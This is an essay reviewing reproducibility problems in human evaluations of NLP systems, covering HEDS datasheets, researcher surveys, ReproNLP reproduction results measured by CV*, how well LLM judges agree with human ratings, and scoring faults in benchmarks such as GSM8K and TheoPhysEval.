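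*The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) presents HEDS, a standard form for describing an experiment in enough detail for others to compare or repeat it. Researchers use it to record, for example, who the evaluators are, what they see, and how the team checks quality and processes the responses. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) point out in *Preregistering NLP Research* that a team can fill in most of the form before the study, so it can also serve as the basis of a pre-registration.

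*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes version 3.0 of the datasheet, which is meant to be clearer and to help researchers complete the form more consistently. It comes with a digital form, documentation and code that exports the answers for inclusion in a paper. Belz and Thomson (2025) published it at a workshop. A completed datasheet would have revealed the one-MAD rule to readers if the authors had described it honestly, but not the counting bug, because the authors did not know about it.

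### What researchers say and what they report

For *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025), Thomson, Reiter and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and another 149 in 2024. The two groups had the same mix of students and non-students, and of NLP and machine-learning specialists. In 2024, 97% thought that work in their field should be easy to recreate, but only 9% were happy with how the field dealt with reproducibility, down from about 17% in 2022. That fall was not statistically significant, nor was the change on any other single question about views or practice.

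The team then grouped the answers under three broader questions. Researchers' involvement in reproduction work and their awareness of its importance had both risen significantly. They were also doing more to make their own work reproducible, but this increase was not significant. These results depend on which answers count as evidence for each broader question. Two people outside the author team decided this. They discussed three questions together and then split the rest between them, so their agreement could not be measured.

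People also tend to overstate their own good habits. In 2024, 81% said they always or frequently took steps to make their published work easy to recreate, which is hard to reconcile with ReproHum's 13%. Of the respondents who had run a human evaluation in the previous five years, 60% said they ran one when reporting metric scores, but a review cited in the survey found human evaluation in only 21 of 115 recent ACL papers with an evaluation. The survey probably attracted people who already cared about reproducibility, as its authors acknowledge.

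Incentives may explain why awareness has grown faster than practice. Nearly two thirds of respondents said they would submit more reproduction papers if conferences reserved places for them. The share who had commented on reproducibility as reviewers fell by about ten percentage points, to 56%. The fall was not significant, but there is no sign that reviewers are becoming stricter.

Mei and colleagues looked at what papers contain instead of asking their authors. They started with 9,172 papers from the main NLP conferences of 2023 to 2025 and used keywords and language models to find those with human evaluations of longer generated texts. They then read 284 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, and recorded which of 20 points each one gave any information on. Half the papers covered seven points or fewer, and none covered all 20.

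| Information given | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Instructions or guidelines for evaluators | 52% |
| Image or code of the rating interface | 28% |
| Procedure for ensuring quality | 22% |
| Criteria for who could take part | 14% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Filtering of responses after collection | 6% |
| Sample size based on a power analysis | 0% |

A power analysis calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The coding was lenient, since a paper got credit for any information at all. In a trial on five papers, the coders matched the lead authors' answers on only 81% of yes-or-no questions, so small differences between the rows mean little.

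These figures support Reiter's point about rating forms, because reviewers could not have seen the form in nearly three quarters of the papers. But the figures measure what the papers report, not how well the experiments were run. A paper could cover all 20 points and still contain the counting bug. The 6% for filtering is particularly hard to interpret, because the other 94% includes papers whose teams kept every response and papers whose teams dropped some without saying so.

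Mei and colleagues also used a language model to code the larger set of 1,891 papers, and found that reporting stayed at much the same level from 2023 to 2025. Many of these papers were under way before researchers could have read the 2024 recommendations, so this result is not a fair test of them. It does suggest that earlier calls for better reporting, including the original HEDS, had made little difference.

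Conference rules cover little of what the paper recommends. Dhar and colleagues compared the ACL's checklist for authors with common concerns about evaluation. The items they matched to human evaluation were about reporting the instructions given to participants and details of their pay. Reporting these would not reveal an improvised exclusion rule or an unchecked script. The ACL conferences, TACL and *Computational Linguistics* are not known to have adopted the paper's recommendations or Reiter's proposal for specialist reviewers, although journals can change their reviewing without much publicity.

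There is no known published criticism of the 2024 paper. The University of Aberdeen's page for it lists nine citations, but the count is undated and probably old. Later work cites the paper as evidence that flawed execution is a problem, and Dhar and colleagues also cite its advice on piloting and pre-registration. The lack of criticism may reflect agreement, but anonymity also makes the findings hard to dispute. Outsiders can question the reasoning or the small sample, but they cannot open the original files and argue that a particular flaw was harmless.

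## What the findings mean for evaluating language models, 2025 and 2026

Because researchers validate LLM judges against human ratings, a mistake in the human study distorts a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the better of two texts 95% of the time, but a bug has reversed the recorded human choice for a random 20% of the pairs. The judge will match the record on only 77% of pairs, so it will look worse than it is. Other bugs make a judge look better. If a script loads system 2's texts in place of system 3's for both the people and the judge, their ratings for system 3 may agree closely even though neither saw its output.

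### How well judges match human ratings

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions people had received. They compared the models' judgments with people's using Cohen's kappa for categories (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and Spearman's correlation for ratings on a scale (1 means models and people put the items in the same order).

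GPT-4o, one of the best models in the test, had an average agreement with human answers of 0.28 on categories and 0.50 on scales. Its agreement reached 0.84 on one test of whether replies followed instructions, but fell to −0.24 on one set of safety ratings. People did not agree much on those safety ratings either. A single person's agreement with the pooled human answers was only 0.27.

Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human data, since Bavaresco and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH from existing datasets without rechecking their quality. Thomson, Reiter and Belz did not name the papers they examined, so outsiders cannot tell whether JUDGE-BENCH includes any of the flawed experiments.

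Those 11 models are now old, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found problems in 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026. Researchers usually report how often a judge's verdict matches the human one, without correcting for matches that occur by chance, as kappa does. If guessing would match half the verdicts, a judge that matches 80% has a kappa of 0.6. *Reliability without Validity* reports that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below the raw match rate on one benchmark. A judge can therefore look better than it is even when the human study contains no mistakes.

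### How closely repeated human evaluations matched

ReproNLP is the yearly exercise in which laboratories repeat published evaluations. For 2025, Belz and colleagues reported eight new reproductions of six experiments. They measured how far the scores differed with CV*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s* / *m*

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the mean score and *s* is the corrected standard deviation. For two runs, *s* is 0.886 times the difference between the scores. Lower values mean closer results. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values up to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

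In one experiment, evaluators rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. One system averaged 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in the reproduction. Shifting the scale to start at 0 gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28 and a difference of 0.86. The corrected standard deviation is 0.762, or 23.2% of the mean, and multiplying by 1.125 gives a CV* of 26.14. That indicates medium reproducibility, but all three systems kept their order because the new evaluators scored every system lower. The reproduction therefore supports the ranking of the systems but not the original score of 4.71.

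| What people judged | Evaluators in the reproduction | Possible answers | Mean CV* | Rankings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 1 to 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Factual truth of scientific definitions | 2 | Yes or no | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | 120 in each of two | One of two | 4.11 | 6 of 6 |

In the factual-truth study, the original evaluators agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions contained errors. For the new pair of evaluators, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the differences between the systems almost disappeared. In the paraphrase study, the four systems ranked in the same order in both reproductions as in the original.

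The gap in CV* between these two studies comes partly from how the scores are expressed. If the factual-truth study had reported the share of definitions without errors, the same answers would give a mean CV* of about 43 instead of 58.71. The paraphrase scores run from −100 to 100, so the shift adds 100 to each, and dividing by these larger numbers keeps CV* low. The rankings show the same contrast and do not depend on how the scores are expressed.

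Belz and colleagues also compiled results for 26 quality criteria from 2023 to 2025. All but one of the criteria judged by seven or more evaluators had a CV* below 23. Results also tended to be closer when evaluators had simpler choices. In their table, seven of the nine criteria with a CV* below 11 had at most three possible answers, though they give the count as seven of eight in the text. Experiments that asked people to compare texts had an average CV* of 16.35, against 23.06 for direct ratings.

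These patterns do not show which property matters most, since many of the larger experiments also used simple choices. One experiment with three evaluators and three possible answers had a CV* below 10 on all three criteria. The exception among the larger experiments was the count of contradicted facts in Puduppully and Lapata's basketball reports, which had a CV* of 84.78, compared with 11.88 for the same evaluators' counts of supported facts. Contradicted facts may be harder to count, but if they are also rarer, the same absolute difference produces a larger CV*.

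A shared bug can keep CV* low. If two laboratories ran the faulty error-counting script from the 2024 paper, their scores could match almost perfectly. If only one of them fixed the script, its results would be more accurate, but CV* would probably rise.

### Using language models to check human studies

Sometimes one reproduction supports the original result and another contradicts it. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, proposed using language models to decide which is more likely to be right. Belz and colleagues adopted the idea for ReproNLP 2025, with this procedure:

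1. Choose as many different models as the original study had evaluators per item.
2. Give the models the original instructions with minimal changes, describe the rating scale in words, and specify an answer format.
3. Extract the answers with a program. If some are unreadable, examine a random 10% of each model's replies and write extra rules to extract them. Replace any that remain unreadable with random answers.
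4. Combine the answers as the original study did, and compare the results with each human study.

The random answers keep the dataset complete, but they can change a ranking. Suppose two systems should get average ratings of 1.0 and 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the models refuse to rate half of the worse system's texts, perhaps because the texts are offensive, random answers averaging 3 will raise its score to 2.0 and put it ahead. Bavaresco and colleagues also replaced invalid answers with random ones, but they published each model's share of valid replies. The ReproNLP overview does not include a count of random answers.

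Three experiments had conflicting results in 2025, and Belz and colleagues considered two of them settled. The case is stronger for the factual-truth study, where the models found error rates of 25%, 35% and 85%, in the same order as the original study and with similarly large gaps. The other experiment compared only two summarisation systems, so the models had an even chance of agreeing with the original study by luck. They gave the systems average ranks of 1.33 and 1.35, while the reproduction that disagreed with the original had 1.49 and 1.46. A few changed answers could reverse either of these small differences.

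The unsettled experiment asked how well systems preserved a sentence's meaning while making it more positive. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) found that a paraphrasing system fell from first place, scoring about 90 out of 100, to last, scoring about 46. The original researchers had used professional annotators, who practised on ten examples and could ask questions. Onderková and colleagues hired crowdworkers and could not hold such a session. Their evaluators hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10). Reproductions can have execution flaws too. The team found that some annotations for nine items had been corrupted when saved, and estimated that this made the averages only about 3.5% less precise.

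The models agreed with the original study on 10 of 15 pairwise rankings and with the reproduction on 9. They had no practice session either, so their rankings could not show how properly briefed evaluators would have answered.

### Are the models likely to be right?

Huidrom and Belz based their case for the method on three earlier experiments, covering five quality criteria. They formed 12 groups of models. These generally agreed with the original study and one reproduction, and disagreed with the other reproduction. The results for grammaticality were mixed.

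Nine of the 12 groups rated summaries of meetings, and their scores correlated with the original study's at 0.89 to 0.97. Much of that correlation came from including human-written summaries, which both the original evaluators and the models rated far above the rest. Recalculating from the published averages without those summaries lowers the correlations to between 0.21 and 0.57, though all nine groups still chose the same best system as the original study. The groups were also not independent, because any two shared at least two of their four models.

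The dissenting reproduction of that experiment still looks suspicious. Its scores barely correlated with any of the others, and Huidrom and Belz suggest that a coding error may have broken the link between items and scores. In an experiment on basketball reports, one reproduction's scores correlated clearly negatively with the other results on two criteria, and they suggest that someone may have accidentally reversed the signs. Someone with the analysis code could test both explanations.

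A bigger worry is that models and people may agree because they share a bias, as Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge. On graded ratings, all the models they tested agreed more with non-experts than with experts, possibly because models and non-experts both respond to surface features of a text. If a study with crowdworkers contradicted one with specialists, models might therefore agree with the crowdworkers even if the specialists were right.

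Belz and colleagues caution that a reproduction may disagree with the models because its evaluators were unusual, not because it was badly run. They still consider the human study that the models agree with more likely to be right, provided the models also agree strongly with each other. Agreement with the models is a reasonable basis for deciding which study's files to inspect first, but a weaker one for deciding which result to believe, particularly when the studies used different kinds of evaluators.

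### Which flaws carry over to LLM judges

Replacing human evaluators with a model removes some of the problems that Thomson, Reiter and Belz found, but most of the errors in code and analysis remain.

| Flaw in a human evaluation | With an LLM judge |
|---|---|
| Loading the wrong system's texts | Same risk |
| A script that loses or miscounts judgments | Same risk |
| Dropping ratings after seeing them | Dropping replies, or changing the judge or prompt, after seeing the scores |
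| Wrong numbers in the paper | Same risk |
| A form that lets people skip a score | Replies that a program cannot read |
| Failing to shuffle the items | No fatigue, but order can still matter within a comparison |
| Publishing workers' identifiers | No risk if no people take part |

Researchers can try many judges and prompts with little effort, which makes it easier to stop at a combination that gives the result they hoped for. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, describes 15 configurations for testing judges on 48 tasks and reports results for all of them, so readers can see how much the choice matters. A team that reports only the best configuration should test it on new items, because some of its lead will be luck. *L2-Bench* also had the judges score expert-written answers, for which its authors had a good idea of the right result. Thomson and Belz's rehearsal with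 invented ratings works in a similar way.

A new problem is that a company can withdraw a language model that researchers use as a judge. In *Challenges in evaluating LLMs*, Reiter (2024) describes reviewing a paper that had used a GPT-3 model he could no longer find. Even the researchers who ran the experiment could not repeat it. He suggests using models with publicly available files, though reviewers may complain that these are not the best models.

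An evaluation that uses an LLM as the judge is easier to repair than one that uses human raters, as long as the model remains available. A team that finds it loaded the wrong texts can load the right ones and run the model again, whereas a human study would need people to rate the correct texts.

### Recent errors in scoring language models

Many tests of language models have fixed answers and need no judge, but scoring errors affect them too. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correct answer to one question was seven dollars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the prices in the question had two decimals.

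About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, roughly 28 of them because of grading faults. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before a revision of the benchmark and second afterwards. Truong and colleagues give its ranks but not its scores, and do not say how much of the change came from grading faults. Most leading models get nearly every GSM8K question right, so a few questions can move a model many places.

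They also developed a way to find such faults without reading thousands of questions. Models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should usually do better on each question. If stronger models do worse on a question, the wording, the answer key or the grader may be at fault. They used this idea to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them.

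Reference answers can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The researchers chose numerical answers partly because an LLM judge would have added another source of error. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the experts who had set those problems found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The paper does not give the earlier score.

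Chandra and colleagues also found, after the final runs, that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they adjusted the grading to allow for the systems' different choices. Changing a grading key after seeing the answers carries some of the same risk as dropping ratings afterwards. Here the risk is small because they disclosed the change and published the problems, and because the answers are hard to guess.

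Scores can differ widely without anyone having made an error. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, gave GPT-6 Astra 63% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99% with another. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. The low and high scores can both be right, but a reader who compares models tested with different harnesses could draw the wrong conclusion.

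### Reiter's advice since 2024

In June 2024, Reiter wrote that ratings by crowdworkers or students might be becoming less meaningful than evaluations by language models. He still saw value in more careful human evaluation, such as marking individual errors or measuring a system's effect on its users. By February 2025, he thought that evaluation technology had improved greatly over ten years but that experimental rigour was still poor. He puts part of the blame on incentives, arguing in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (2025) that academic culture places little value on careful evaluation and that companies treat benchmarks as marketing.

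Reiter's most practical advice is in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025). He considers evaluation code "almost certainly buggy" and recommends spending an hour or two looking through some of the data, the system outputs and the evaluation results for anything odd. For example, if a simple model gets a perfect score on a hard task, its training data may have included the answers.

He also recalls a ReproHum case in which two systems performed identically. The team investigated and found a bug in the code that prepared the outputs for evaluation. This suggests that the wrong texts affected the results in at least one experiment, which the 2024 paper had left unclear.

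A short check can work well when errors are common. If 28 of 100 questions have grading faults, someone who checks how the grader marked several models' answers to ten random questions has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one faulty question. The mistakes in the physics solutions were much harder to find, since only a specialist who reworked the problem could have spotted them.
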